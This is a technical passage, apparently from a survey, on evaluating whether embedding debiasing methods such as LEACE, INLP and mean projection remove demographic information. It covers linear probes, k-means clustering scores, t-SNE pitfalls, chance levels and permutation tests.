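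The theorem applies to a finite sample as well as to a population, so LEACE makes the group averages exactly equal on the sample used to fit it. If an evaluator then trains a logistic regression on that same sample, the fitted probe gives every item the same score, because the logistic loss is strictly convex and any probe whose scores vary does worse than a constant. AUROC counts a tie as half a win, so the result is exactly 0.5. He and colleagues got this value for all 85 pairs of face attributes they tested, in every fold and with all four image models. This procedure gives 0.5 whatever the photographs show, so the result is no evidence about new photographs.

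On people whom the eraser had not seen, a new linear probe scored between 0.538 and 0.554 on average. The eraser estimates the group averages from a sample, so it deletes a slightly wrong direction and leaves a small difference behind. For $d$ dimensions, $n$ fitting items and a share $p$ in one group, He and colleagues estimate that a linear score perfectly aligned with this leftover difference would have an AUROC of about

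$$\Phi\left(\sqrt{\frac{d-1}{2n\,p(1-p)}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 768 dimensions and equal groups, this gives 0.65 for 10,000 fitting items and 0.55 for 100,000. A real probe will usually do worse because it has to estimate the leftover direction from its own data. The formula doesn't contain the strength of the original signal, provided that signal was strong to begin with. A slightly elevated score on new data may therefore call for a larger fitting sample, and papers should state how many items they used to fit the eraser.

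Equal averages don't rule out accurate linear classification either, because accuracy is not a convex loss. Suppose all the men are at 0 on a line, 90% of the women are at −1 and 10% are at +9. Both groups average 0, so logistic regression returns a constant. Yet a threshold at −0.5 classifies 95% of a balanced set correctly, and ranking people from right to left gives an AUROC of 0.9. A version of this problem occurs in brain imaging, where *Representation of color, form, and their conjunction* warns that a linear classifier can distinguish two conditions with identical centres purely because their noise has a different covariance. Real embeddings are rarely this lopsided, but a probe that doesn't test for nonlinear patterns can miss a lot.

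### How distance translates into accuracy

For bell-shaped groups there is an exact formula linking the distance between group averages to the best possible accuracy. Assume that the groups are equally large and have the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and define

$$D = \sqrt{(\mu_1 - \mu_0)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\mu_1 - \mu_0)}.$$

$D$ is the distance between the group averages in standard deviations, measured along the direction that separates the groups best. Along that direction, the groups form two normal curves with a standard deviation of 1 and centres $D$ apart. The best cut is halfway between the centres, so an item is classified correctly unless it lies more than $D/2$ from its own centre towards the other. The best accuracy is therefore $\Phi(D/2)$, which is one minus the error rate $\Phi(-D/2)$ that *Pivotal Estimation of Linear Discriminant Analysis in High Dimensions* (2023) gives.

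| Distance $D$ | Best accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 54% | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 0.64 |
| 1 | 69% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.92 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.98 |

An eraser that reduces the distance $D$ from 2 to 0.2 lowers the probe's accuracy from 84% to 54%. With 100 test items, the standard error is 5 points, so the evaluator couldn't distinguish 54% from guessing.

Small differences add up across dimensions. If the groups differ by a tenth of a standard deviation on each of 768 uncorrelated dimensions, $D$ is $0.1 \times \sqrt{768}$, or about 2.8, and a probe can reach 92% accuracy. No single dimension would look suspicious, since each alone gives just 52%.

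The formula is a poor substitute for a held-out test. When an evaluator estimates $D$ from a sample, random error in each dimension also adds up. *Notes on the Theory of Statistical Symbol Recognition* (2026) recommends correcting for this error because the uncorrected estimate can be far too large. For example, with 768 dimensions and 1,000 items per group, two identical groups would appear about 1.2 standard deviations apart, even if the covariance were known exactly. The formula would then give an accuracy of 73% when the true accuracy is 50%.

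### Replacing dimensions in face vectors

Zhao and colleagues used linear probes to check a debiasing method called SFID, which assumes that a few dimensions of the vector hold most of the demographic information. SFID trains a random forest (a classifier made of many decision trees) to predict a demographic attribute and picks the dimensions that the forest relies on most. It then replaces their values with averages from photographs that the forest classified with low confidence. They applied SFID to the 512-number vectors that the image model CLIP produces for FairFace, a set of face photographs labelled by race, gender and age. They replaced 100 dimensions for each attribute and trained new logistic-regression probes.

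| Attribute | Chance | Original vectors | 100 dimensions replaced | 5 directions deleted | 10 directions deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 50% | 94.66% | 94.04% | 67.66% | 59.25% |
| Race (7 groups) | 14.3% | 71.44% | 70.86% | 27.45% | 19.13% |
| Age (9 groups) | 11.1% | 60.23% | 59.61% | 30.00% | 29.58% |

Replacing almost a fifth of each vector lowered accuracy by less than one point. If gender were spread evenly over 512 uncorrelated dimensions, deleting any 100 of them would lower an accuracy of 94.7% to about 92.6%, according to the distance formula. SFID replaced the 100 that seemed most informative, yet accuracy fell by less than that, so the other dimensions must largely duplicate the gender information in the ones it replaced.

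The last two columns show Zhao and colleagues' own method, which uses INLP to find directions that mix many dimensions. It removes far more, though probe accuracy doesn't fall to chance for any attribute, and deleting more directions damages other information. Deleting ten directions for race also lowered accuracy on gender to 68.32%. Deleting ten for age lowered gender accuracy to 55.49%, which is lower than after deleting ten directions for gender itself. An evaluator who probes only for the targeted attribute would miss this damage.

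These large differences between the methods nearly disappeared when CLIP classified people by occupation. On FACET, a set of photographs of people in 52 occupations, Zhao and colleagues measured how much more often CLIP assigned each occupation to one demographic group than to another. The average gap was 11.60 points originally, 10.15 with SFID and 9.94 after deleting five directions. SFID, which barely affected the probe, thus reduced the gap almost as much as deleting five directions, which removed most of the linear signal. The comparison is loose because the gaps and the probe results come from different sets of photographs.

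### One projection or many

Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, replaced INLP's many rounds with one step called mean projection, which takes the difference between the two groups' average vectors and deletes that direction from every vector. They tested both methods on GloVe word embeddings, using 7,500 words on each side of the "he" minus "she" direction. Before debiasing, a linear classifier separated the two groups perfectly. One mean projection reduced its accuracy to 50.6%, while INLP needed 14 rounds to reach 50.51%. With a third group of neutral words, mean projection deleted two directions and left accuracy at 34.2%, close to the chance level of 33.3%. INLP took 12 rounds to reach 34.9%.

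The equal-means theorem, published a year later, explains why one step of mean projection is enough. Mean projection makes the two groups' averages identical, so a linear probe trained with a convex loss can't do better on the fitting data than a constant prediction. Haghighatkhah and colleagues ran INLP with directions taken from an SVM. An SVM's direction depends mainly on the words near the boundary between the groups, so the averages can still differ after that direction is removed.

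A few outliers can pull a group's average away from most of its points. Haghighatkhah and colleagues prove that for some arrangements of points, whichever single direction a projection deletes, the best linear classifier afterwards makes at most about $m/d$ mistakes, where $m$ is the size of the smaller group and $d$ is the number of dimensions. With 7,500 words per group and 300 dimensions, that would be about 25 mistakes in 15,000 words. The GloVe results are far from this worst case, but only a held-out test could have established that.

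Other tests on the same embedding gave conflicting results about how much gender information was left. A small neural network still predicted gender with 81.6% accuracy after mean projection and 85.0% after 35 rounds of INLP, so neither method removed the nonlinear information. But when k-means was applied to the most strongly gendered words, its clusters barely matched gender. Their V-measure, which scores the agreement between clusters and groups, was 0.53% after mean projection and 0.67% after INLP, where 100% would be perfect agreement. The clustering results, like those from the linear probes, therefore suggested that debiasing had succeeded.

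INLP's extra rounds also changed the embedding in ways unrelated to gender. INLP replaced 43 of the 120 nearest neighbours of 40 randomly chosen words, while mean projection replaced 8. INLP also raised the correlation between the embedding's word similarities and human judgments from 0.373 to 0.489. To test whether removing gender caused this improvement, Haghighatkhah and colleagues applied one mean projection and then removed 34 random directions. The correlation averaged 0.478, so most of the improvement came from having fewer dimensions. Once a held-out linear probe has reached chance, further rounds of INLP mainly make it harder to tell what the debiasing did.

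## Running k-means and scoring the clusters

K-means doesn't use the group labels, so an evaluator can cluster and score the same items without setting aside a training set. Items used to fit the eraser should still stay out. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose equal numbers of items from each group, fix their labels, and use the same items before and after debiasing.
2. Decide how to scale the vectors, and scale both versions the same way.
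3. Run k-means with as many clusters as groups, from at least ten different starts, and keep the run with the smallest squared distances between items and their cluster centres.
4. Match the clusters to the groups in whichever way gives the most agreement, and calculate a score.

Scaling, the number of clusters and the number of starts look like technicalities, but any of them can change the result completely.

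### What k-means minimises

For items $x_i$ and cluster centres $c_k$, k-means minimises

$$\sum_i \min_k \lVert x_i - c_k \rVert^2,$$

the total squared distance from each item to the nearest centre. scikit-learn's *Clustering* guide calls this total the inertia. K-means finds the demographic groups only if dividing the items that way lowers the inertia more than any other division.

Suppose the vectors represent texts, with women's texts at +1 and men's at −1 on one axis. On another axis, legal texts are at +10 and medical texts at −10, and each gender wrote half of each. If the texts are divided by topic, each is 1 unit from its cluster's centre, so the average squared distance is 1. If they are divided by gender, each is 10 units away and the average is 100. K-means minimizes this average, so it divides the texts by topic. Each cluster is then half women's texts, which gives an accuracy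 of 50% for gender, while a linear probe that uses the gender axis gets 100%.

The score also changes abruptly. If the genders were at +11 and −11, k-means would divide the texts by gender and score 100%. At +9 and −9 it would divide them by topic and score 50%, although a probe would still make no mistakes. A debiasing method can therefore lower clustering accuracy from perfect to chance by shrinking the gender difference slightly, if that makes it smaller than the next largest difference in the data.

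### Scaling, number of clusters and restarts

Standardising each axis to variance one puts the four kinds of text at the corners of a square. Splitting them by gender then gives the same inertia as splitting them by topic, so the score depends on where the algorithm starts. Standardising hasn't added or removed any information about gender. It makes sense to use the scale on which later applications will compare the vectors. People usually compare word embeddings by cosine similarity, which ignores length. The equivalent for k-means is to rescale every vector to length one, because the squared distance between two such vectors is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity.

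The scikit-learn guide also suggests reducing very high-dimensional data with principal component analysis (PCA) before clustering, because distances become inflated in many dimensions. PCA keeps the directions with the most variance. In the example, reducing the data to one dimension would keep topic and discard gender, so an evaluator who uses PCA should check that PCA itself hasn't removed the demographic information.

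With two demographic groups, k-means is normally run with two clusters. With four clusters, it would separate every combination of gender and topic in the example, and each cluster would contain only one gender. Extra clusters can reveal a demographic difference hidden by a larger difference, such as topic, but they make the scores harder to interpret, so the two-cluster result should be reported as well.

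The algorithm can also stop at a clustering that doesn't minimise inertia. If it starts from a woman's and a man's text on the same topic, it divides the texts by gender and stops, because each text is 10 units from its own cluster's centre and about 10.2 from the other. Starting from two randomly chosen corners gives this result one time in three. The k-means++ method chooses starting points that tend to be far apart, which lowers the probability to about 0.5%. The evaluator should run the algorithm several times and keep the run with the lowest inertia. Keeping the run with the highest accuracy would use the group labels to choose the clusters, and in this example the reported accuracy would be 100% instead of 50%.

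According to scikit-learn's documentation, *KMeans* has defaulted to a single run since version 1.4 when k-means++ picks the starting points. Earlier versions defaulted to ten. The documentation recommends several runs for sparse high-dimensional data, so it is safer to set the number explicitly.

Some papers average over runs instead. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings* (2024) clusters the 50 most stereotyped male and female professions and reports mean accuracies of 59.7% and 57.4% over 15 runs for its two debiasing methods, with spreads of 1.7 and 1.1 points. The spread shows how much the result depends on the run, but the average includes any runs that got stuck in a poor local optimum.

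### Clustering accuracy and V-measure

Let $n$ be the number of items and $n_{gk}$ the number from group $g$ in cluster $k$. Clustering accuracy is

$$a = \frac{1}{n} \max_{\pi} \sum_k n_{\pi(k),k},$$

where $\pi$ matches each cluster to a different group. With two clusters there are only two possible matchings, and if one gives an accuracy of 40%, the other gives 60%. The accuracy can therefore never be below 50%, and on a short list of items even random clusters usually score somewhat above it.

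With more than two groups, accuracy doesn't fully reflect which groups the misplaced people come from. Rosenberg and Hirschberg (2007) call this the "problem of matching" in *V-Measure*. Suppose there are three groups of five people and three clusters of five, and three people in each cluster belong to its matching group. The other two might both come from the same group, or one from each of the remaining groups. Accuracy is 60% in both cases, but it is easier to infer a member's group from a cluster that mixes only two groups.

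V-measure takes this into account by using entropy, the average uncertainty about a label in bits. With $G$ for the group and $K$ for the cluster, it combines

$$h = 1 - \frac{H(G \mid K)}{H(G)}, \qquad c = 1 - \frac{H(K \mid G)}{H(K)}, \qquad V = \frac{2hc}{h+c}.$$

Here $H(G)$ is the uncertainty about an item's group, and $H(G \mid K)$ is what remains after learning its cluster:

$$H(G) = -\sum_g \frac{n_g}{n} \log_2 \frac{n_g}{n}, \qquad H(G \mid K) = -\sum_{g,k} \frac{n_{gk}}{n} \log_2 \frac{n_{gk}}{n_k},$$

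where $n_g$ and $n_k$ are the sizes of the group and the cluster. Swapping the roles of $G$ and $K$ gives the other two entropies. Homogeneity, $h$, is 1 when every cluster contains only one group. Completeness, $c$, is 1 when every group is entirely in one cluster. Putting all the items in a single cluster makes completeness perfect but homogeneity zero, so V is zero.

In the example with three groups, V is 0.39 when the two mismatched people in each cluster come from the same group and 0.14 when they come from different groups. V also handles extra clusters better than accuracy does. When four clusters recover the combinations of gender and topic, homogeneity is 1, completeness is 0.5 and V is 0.67. Accuracy is 50%, because each gender is matched to one cluster and the other two clusters are left unmatched.

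For two equal groups and two equal clusters there is a simple conversion. The uncertainty about an item's group is one bit at the start. Within each cluster, a share $a$ of the items belongs to the matching group, so homogeneity and completeness are equal and

$$V = 1 + a \log_2 a + (1-a)\log_2(1-a).$$

This is 1 minus the binary entropy of $a$.

| Clustering accuracy | V-measure |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
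| 53.3% | 0.003 |
| 60% | 0.03 |
| 75% | 0.19 |
| 85.6% | 0.41 |
| 92.5% | 0.62 |
| 99.9% | 0.99 |

Gonen and Goldberg found an accuracy of 92.5% for Hard-Debiased, which corresponds to a V-measure (V) of about 0.62. Ravfogel and colleagues report a V of 0.0031 after INLP, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 53%. When accuracy $a$ is near chance, V is roughly $2.9(a - \tfrac{1}{2})^2$, so halving the distance from 50% divides V by about four. The same result therefore looks more impressive as a V-measure than as an accuracy. Papers also often write V as a percentage, so a reader could mistake "0.31%" for an accuracy.

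The conversion is only approximate when the clusters differ in size. According to the scikit-learn guide, V is identical to normalised mutual information (with the arithmetic mean), and neither score corrects for chance. Both tend to rise with the number of clusters, whatever the vectors contain. The library also provides adjusted mutual information, which does correct for chance.

### Why two clusters always have a flat boundary

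High accuracy with two clusters proves that a linear classifier can also separate the groups on the same items. K-means puts an item $x$ in cluster 1 if it is closer to $c_1$ than to $c_2$. Writing out the squared distances and cancelling $\lVert x \rVert^2$ turns this condition into

$$2(c_1 - c_2) \cdot x > \lVert c_1 \rVert^2 - \lVert c_2 \rVert^2.$$

With two clusters, k-means assigns each vector to the nearer centre, so the boundary is the hyperplane halfway between the two centres. Like a linear probe, this rule compares a weighted sum of the vector's numbers with a threshold. Clustering accuracy therefore cannot exceed the accuracy of the best linear split of the same points.

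Gonen and Goldberg's k-means result shows that some linear classifier must label at least 92.5% of those 1,000 debiased words correctly, because the boundary between two k-means clusters is flat. The success of their own classifier didn't show this, since it was nonlinear. The reasoning doesn't extend to three or more clusters, because the boundary can bend when several clusters are matched to one group.

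However, a trained probe may not find the best linear split, so k-means can beat it. Suppose 75% of group A is at +1 on a line and 25% is at −3, while 75% of group B is at −1 and 25% is at +3. Both groups average zero. By the equal-means theorem, a logistic regression would give every point the same score, and LEACE would not move the points.

K-means puts its centres at −1.5 and +1.5 and divides the points at zero. The cluster on the right contains 75% of group A and 25% of group B, so the accuracy is 75% and V is 0.19. No linear split of these points does better. An evaluator therefore needn't suspect a bug when k-means succeeds and a logistic probe fails.

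### Why not to cluster a t-SNE plot

Many debiasing papers include a t-SNE plot in which two coloured clouds of points merge after debiasing. The t-SNE method draws high-dimensional data in two dimensions. It converts each item's distances to all other items into probabilities of being neighbours, adjusting the distance scale for each item so that every item has about the same effective number of neighbours. It then arranges the points on the plane so that their neighbour probabilities match the original ones as closely as possible.

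Because the scale varies from item to item, t-SNE enlarges dense clusters and shrinks sparse ones, and the gaps between clusters may mean nothing. K-means relies on these distances, so running it on the plot's coordinates tests the plot rather than the representation. In the example with genders and topics, t-SNE would probably show four separate clusters, and which of them k-means grouped together would depend on where t-SNE happened to place them.

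*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) shows that very different datasets can produce the same t-SNE plot. Adding a constant to every squared distance between items doesn't change t-SNE's output. With a large enough constant, all the items are almost equally far apart, yet the plot can still show perfectly separated clusters. Bergam and colleagues built such an "impostor" for a dataset of 2,638 cells, and its plot was hard to tell from the original. They also took 200 equidistant points, changed the squared distances by at most 1%, and got very different plots. Distances in high-dimensional data are often nearly equal, so this instability could well affect embeddings.

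Even on the original vectors, clustering accuracy doesn't show how wide the gap between groups is, and neither does a t-SNE plot. Adding a constant to every squared distance raises the inertia of every division into two clusters by the same amount, so the best division stays the same. The silhouette score does measure the gap. For each item, it subtracts the average distance to the item's own group from the average distance to the other group, then divides by the larger of the two averages. The average score over all items is near 0 when the groups are barely separated and near 1 when they are far apart. An evaluator can calculate it from the original vectors, using the demographic groups as the clusters.

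Individual points are a bigger problem for t-SNE than for k-means. Bergam and colleagues added one point at the overall average of data with two clear clusters, and the clusters disappeared from the plot. One such point barely moves a k-means centre that averages hundreds of items. T-SNE also can't draw one point far away from all the others, and in their experiments distant outliers often ended up inside ordinary clusters. K-means, by contrast, may use one of its two clusters for a few extreme items. Accuracy is then near 50% whatever the other items look like. A t-SNE plot may not reveal the cause, but reporting the size of each cluster does.

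Ravfogel and colleagues clustered both the t-SNE coordinates and the original vectors. Before debiasing, V was 0.84 on the coordinates and 1.00 on the vectors, so in this case the plot made the groups look less separable than they were. After debiasing, both scores were close to zero. A t-SNE plot is fine as an illustration, but the reported score should come from the vectors.

### Clustering after FaRM

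In *Learning Fair Representations via Rate-Distortion Maximization*, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi (2022) debias GloVe word embeddings with FaRM, a method that trains a neural network to spread out the vectors within each demographic group until they no longer resemble one another. The gender labels came from the words' projections on a gender direction. K-means with two clusters gave a V-measure of 99.9% before debiasing and 0.006% afterwards, compared with the 0.31% reported for INLP.

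The fiftyfold difference in V corresponds to a small difference in accuracy, about 50.5% versus 53.3%. The methods differ far more on a nonlinear probe, a small neural network that predicted gender with 53.9% accuracy after FaRM and 86.3% after INLP.

FaRM also has an advantage on this test because k-means finds compact clusters, and FaRM is trained to make each gender group less compact. The correlation between the embedding's word similarities and human judgments fell from 0.374 to 0.242 on one standard list and from 0.695 to 0.503 on another, so FaRM changed much more than the gender information. Part-of-speech tagging scores fell less, from 95.2% to 93.0%.

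In a variant of the method, a classifier's accuracy at predicting gender fell to 49.8%, but the 300-dimensional embedding collapsed to two dimensions and lost most of its other information. K-means would probably give a V near zero for that embedding too. A low V is therefore a good result only if a test shows that the embedding kept its other information. One such test is to cluster the same words by an unrelated property, such as topic, before and after debiasing.

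### Clustering after adversarial debiasing

Gonen and Goldberg expected adversarial debiasing of word embeddings to leave as much bias as the methods they had tested, but they did not test it. *Using Adversarial Debiasing to Remove Bias from Word Embeddings* (Kenna, 2021) did so on a very small scale, with word2vec trained on the text of Kafka's *Metamorphosis*. The adversary's target was each word's projection on the "he" minus "she" direction. Kenna then clustered the 200 most biased words on each side.

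| Embedding | k-means accuracy | Neighbour correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.4% | 0.884 |
| Gender direction deleted | 88.9% | 0.693 |
| Adversarially debiased | 66% | 0.431 |

The accuracy after deleting the gender direction is close to Gonen and Goldberg's 92.5%, which suggests the tiny corpus behaves somewhat like a large one. Adversarial debiasing did much better, and the neighbour test supports this, so Gonen and Goldberg's guess looks wrong for this embedding.

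There are good reasons not to generalise from Kenna's result. The vocabulary has only 1,312 words, so the 400 test words make up about 30% of it and must include many with weak associations. The text is a novella about Gregor Samsa and his family, so words associated with "he" and "she" probably also reflect what particular characters do. The adversarial version also had 750 more rounds of training than the other two, and Kenna doesn't compare it with an embedding trained for equally long without an adversary. Some of the improvement may therefore come from vectors moving away from the positions that determined their labels.

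### Clustering by five attributes

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *A Multibias-mitigated and Sentiment Knowledge Enriched Transformer for Debiasing*, tried to remove five kinds of bias from GloVe. For each, they defined a direction from pairs of words, selected the words most aligned with it, and ran k-means with two clusters. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after debiasing for three list lengths. These lengths apparently count the words on each side, since a score such as 86.5% isn't possible with 100 words in total.

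| Attribute | Top 100 | Top 500 | Top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 100.0 → 86.0 | 99.9 → 68.7 | 99.7 → 55.3 |
| Religion | 99.5 → 97.0 | 95.7 → 86.8 | 96.6 → 81.6 |
| LGBTQ+ | 100.0 → 94.5 | 99.7 → 90.7 | 99.3 → 91.1 |
| Age | 100.0 → 100.0 | 100.0 → 99.2 | 99.3 → 98.9 |
| Race | 86.5 → 86.5 | 75.3 → 75.1 | 54.5 → 54.4 |

Debiasing barely changed clustering accuracy for race, which went from 54.5% to 54.4% with the longest list. The final score is slightly lower than the one for gender, so comparing only the scores after debiasing would wrongly suggest that the method removed race and gender about equally well. Because the original score for race is close to 50%, Wang and colleagues suggest that racial bias is more implicit in text, but the score is that low only with the longest list. With the shortest list it is 86.5%, and debiasing didn't change that either.

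The race direction is doubtful. Wang and colleagues give the example pairs slave–secondary, group–tribe, easy task–cake walk and master–primary. These look like entries from a guide to inclusive wording, each pairing a discouraged term with its replacement, and the difference between "master" and "primary" has little to do with how text describes racial groups. A low score for this attribute is therefore very weak evidence about race in GloVe.

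The race result is still a good real example of k-means missing a difference that a linear probe would find. The 2,000 words come from opposite ends of the race direction, so a cut across that direction should separate them almost perfectly before debiasing. K-means scores 54.5% because the words differ more in other ways.

The age results are the reverse, with near-perfect clusters that remain after debiasing. Wang and colleagues attribute this to neutral uses of words like "old", as in "an old tree". Their choice of word pairs could also explain this, because health–disease, work–retirement and education–pension mix age with medicine and employment. Deleting one direction wouldn't stop words about illness from clustering.

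For gender, the result depends on how many words are clustered. Accuracy after debiasing is 86.0% for the 100 most biased words on each side and 55.3% for the top 1,000, so the most strongly gendered words remain fairly easy to separate. Before deleting the gender direction, the method removes one other direction from the embedding, chosen to give the lowest clustering accuracy on the most biased words. The final evaluation uses the same kind of score on the same kind of words, so it is not an independent test. Choosing the direction on one set of words and scoring the clusters on another would have avoided this.

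Wang and colleagues also clustered vectors of face photographs. After debiasing, accuracy fell from 74.3% to 61.0% for the 100 most gender-aligned images and from 64.5% to 53.3% for the top 500. The original image vectors were much harder to cluster by gender than the original word vectors, which started at 99.9%, so debiasing had less room to lower the score.

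## Setting the chance level

The chance level is 50% only when there are two groups of equal size and the probe is scored on new items, though evaluators usually compare accuracy with 50%. Unequal groups, scoring on the training data, and picking the best match between clusters and groups can each raise accuracy well above 50% even when the representations contain no information about group.

### Unequal groups and clusters

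If 80% of the people in a test set are men, a probe that predicts "man" for everyone scores 80%. The chance level is therefore 80%, not 50%, and a probe with 82% accuracy is 2 points above it. Papers should report the share of the largest group next to the accuracy.

For clustering, the baseline also depends on cluster sizes. Let $p$ be the share of men and $q$ the share of items in the cluster matched to men. If the clusters are unrelated to gender, they agree with it on average for a share $pq + (1-p)(1-q)$ of the items. With 80% men, that is 50% for two equal clusters, 74% for clusters split 90/10 and 79% for clusters split 99/1. K-means can produce a 99/1 split when a few vectors are outliers. If debiasing created such outliers, clustering accuracy could rise from 50% to 79% without any change in the amount of gender information in the vectors. V-measure would stay near zero.

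### Separating random labels

In 1965 Thomas Cover worked out how many ways of dividing points into two groups a flat boundary can achieve. For $m$ points in $n$ dimensions and a linear classifier with an intercept, *Brains and pseudorandom generators* (2013) gives the maximum as

$$2\sum_{i=0}^{n} \binom{m-1}{i}.$$

Points reach this maximum when they are in general position, which means roughly that no three lie on a line, no four on a plane, and so on up to the number of dimensions. The four corners of a square, for example, have 16 possible labellings, and the formula gives 14 that a straight line can separate. The other two put diagonally opposite corners in the same group.

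There are $2^m$ labellings in total. The share that a linear classifier can separate equals the probability of at most $n$ heads in $m-1$ tosses of a fair coin, a form of the result that *Aspects of a phase transition in high-dimensional random geometry* (2021) also uses. For BERT's 768 dimensions, the share drops from nearly everything to nearly nothing over a few hundred items:

| Items | Random labellings that are linearly separable |
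|---|---|
| 769 or fewer | 100% |
| 1,400 | 99.99% |
| 1,538 | 50% |
| 1,700 | 0.004% |

With the 4,096-dimensional vectors of Llama-3.1-8B, a linear probe could almost certainly separate 1,000 training items perfectly even if their labels were random. Perfectly separating women from men on those items is therefore not evidence that the vectors encode gender. The chance of perfectly separating randomly labeled items falls to 50% at 8,194 items.

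Real vectors often have more structure than general position allows, and *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) notes that this reduces the number of separable labellings. Debiasing reduces it further by deleting dimensions. INLP removed 360 dimensions from BERT's vectors, leaving 408, which lowers the halfway point from 1,538 items to 818. Training accuracy can therefore fall after debiasing even when the labels are meaningless.

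Scoring a probe on new items keeps memorisation from inflating its accuracy, since a probe that has memorised random labels is right about half the time on items it hasn't seen. K-means doesn't have this problem because it ignores the labels.

### The bonus from matching clusters to groups

Clustering accuracy has a smaller bias of its own. Take $n$ items in two equal groups and two equal clusters, with random labels. Under a fixed matching, accuracy varies around 50% with a standard deviation of $1/(2\sqrt{n})$. Choosing the better matching turns every result below 50% into one equally far above it. A normally distributed value is on average about 0.8 standard deviations from its mean, so the expected accuracy is

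$$0.5 + \frac{0.4}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

When there are two groups and accuracy is computed with whichever matching of labels to groups scores higher, a random labelling scores about 54% on average for 100 items and 51.3% for 1,000. About one random labelling in twenty scores above $0.5 + 0.98/\sqrt{n}$, which is 59.8% for 100 items and 53.1% for 1,000.

By these limits, neither the 59.7% nor the 57.4% from the 2024 study of contextual word embeddings, which used 50 professions on each side, is clearly above chance. Wang and colleagues' 55.3% for gender is lower, but it comes from about 2,000 words, for which the limit is 52.2%. If their clusters were roughly equal in size, this score is better evidence that the groups were still separable.

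### Permutation tests

A permutation test measures the chance level instead of deriving it. For a probe, the steps are:

1. Train and score the probe as usual.
2. Shuffle the group labels among the items, which keeps the group sizes but makes membership random.
3. Repeat the whole procedure with the shuffled labels, including any choice of settings, and note the score.
4. Do this $m$ times, for instance 999, and count the number $b$ of shuffled scores that are at least as high as the real one.
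5. Report $p = (b+1)/(m+1)$.

For k-means, the evaluator can keep the same clusters and redo only the matching each time the group labels are shuffled. The shuffled scores then include the gain from choosing the best match and the effect of unequal cluster sizes.

Many programs report $b/m$ instead, which can be zero. Phipson and Smyth (2010) show in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* that this understates the p-value by about $1/m$. With 1,000 shuffles for each of 30,000 genes that don't differ at all, about 30 genes would get a p-value of exactly zero and remain significant after any correction for multiple testing. Probing all 32 layers of a language model raises a milder version of this problem. Dividing the usual 5% threshold by 32 gives 0.0016, and a p-value that small requires at least 639 shuffles.

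The null hypothesis depends on what the evaluator shuffles:

| Shuffled | Null hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Group labels of the test items only | The trained probe's predictions are unrelated to the group |
| All group labels, with retraining | The vectors are unrelated to the group |
| Group labels among items with the same task label, with retraining | Within each task label, the vectors are unrelated to the group |
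| Each dimension's values, within each group | Within each group, the dimensions are unrelated to one another |

Shuffling only the test labels takes little compute. *MegNIST, A Benchmark for Non-Invasive Inner Speech Decoding* (2026) does it 100,000 times for a classifier that guesses which of ten digits a person is silently saying. Chance is 10%, the score needed for significance at the 1% level is 12.3%, and the classifier reached 22.6%. Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman (2016), in *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing*, prefer shuffling all the labels and retraining, because that tests whether any classifier of this kind could learn the difference. They call the distinction subtle and have no formal analysis of it. Shuffling only the test labels seems enough to show that vectors leak demographic information, since a single working probe demonstrates the leak.

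Accuracy well above 50% may not be statistically significant when there are few items. The manual *Feature-Based Time-Series Analysis in R using the theft Package* (2022) gives a two-class example in which accuracies of 64%, 68% and 69% all had a p-value of 0.07 after correction for multiple comparisons.

The third row of the table applies when the group is correlated with the task. *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests* (2020) describes a test of this kind, which stays valid when the groups differ in how often they have the positive outcome. The fourth row comes from *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance* (Ojala and Garriga, 2010), which tests whether a classifier uses the dependence between features. Applied to a probe for gender, this test would show whether the probe needs combinations of dimensions or could do as well using each one separately.

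### Shuffling people instead of items

All these tests assume that the labels are interchangeable under the null hypothesis. Four hundred tweets by one user share a label, so shuffling labels tweet by tweet creates datasets that could never have occurred and usually makes the p-value too small. The evaluator has to shuffle labels between users instead, so that each user's tweets still share one label. *Refit the Probe* (2026) similarly exchanges the labels of whole sequences, and on a task with two possible answers, its probes with shuffled labels averaged between 49.8% and 50.2%.

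Shuffling labels by person can also expose a bad split, in which the same people appear in the training and test data. A probe can then score above 50% by identifying each person and predicting the shuffled label they had in training. *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures* (2017) uses this to detect medical classifiers that identify the patient rather than the disease. The further the centre of the shuffled AUROCs is from 0.5, the stronger the identification.

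The number of people sets a lower limit on the p-value, however many items each person contributes. *Beyond Perfect Scores* (2026), which shuffles labels between groups of items, points out that the smallest possible p-value is one divided by the number of distinct labellings. Three women and three men can be labelled in 20 distinct ways, so the p-value cannot fall below 0.05.

Labels also stop being interchangeable if the eraser was fitted on the items being tested. LEACE makes the group averages equal for the real labels but not for shuffled ones, so the real labels can score lower than nearly all the shuffled ones, as with the AUROC of exactly 0.5 on the fitting data. The permutation test should exclude any data used to fit the eraser.

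### Control tasks and untrained encoders

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tests whether a probe finds part of speech in a model's vectors or just memorises the tag of each word. The control task gives every word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and keeps that tag wherever the word occurs. The language model, ELMo, can't have encoded these tags, so a probe has to learn them by recognising the words. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

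| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Same network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger network memorises so well that its 0.1-point advantage on the real tags is hard to credit to ELMo. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely lowered accuracy on the real tags but made memorising much harder. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain such probes, didn't reliably help.

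For demographic probes, the equivalent control gives each person a random group label and attaches it to everything that person wrote. On PAN16, which has 436 users, this control would show how much of the 60.1% accuracy for gender could come from recognising users. If nobody appears in both the training and test sets, memorised labels don't help with new people, and the control score falls to chance. The control is therefore most informative when such a split isn't possible, for example when a few names are repeated across many sentences.

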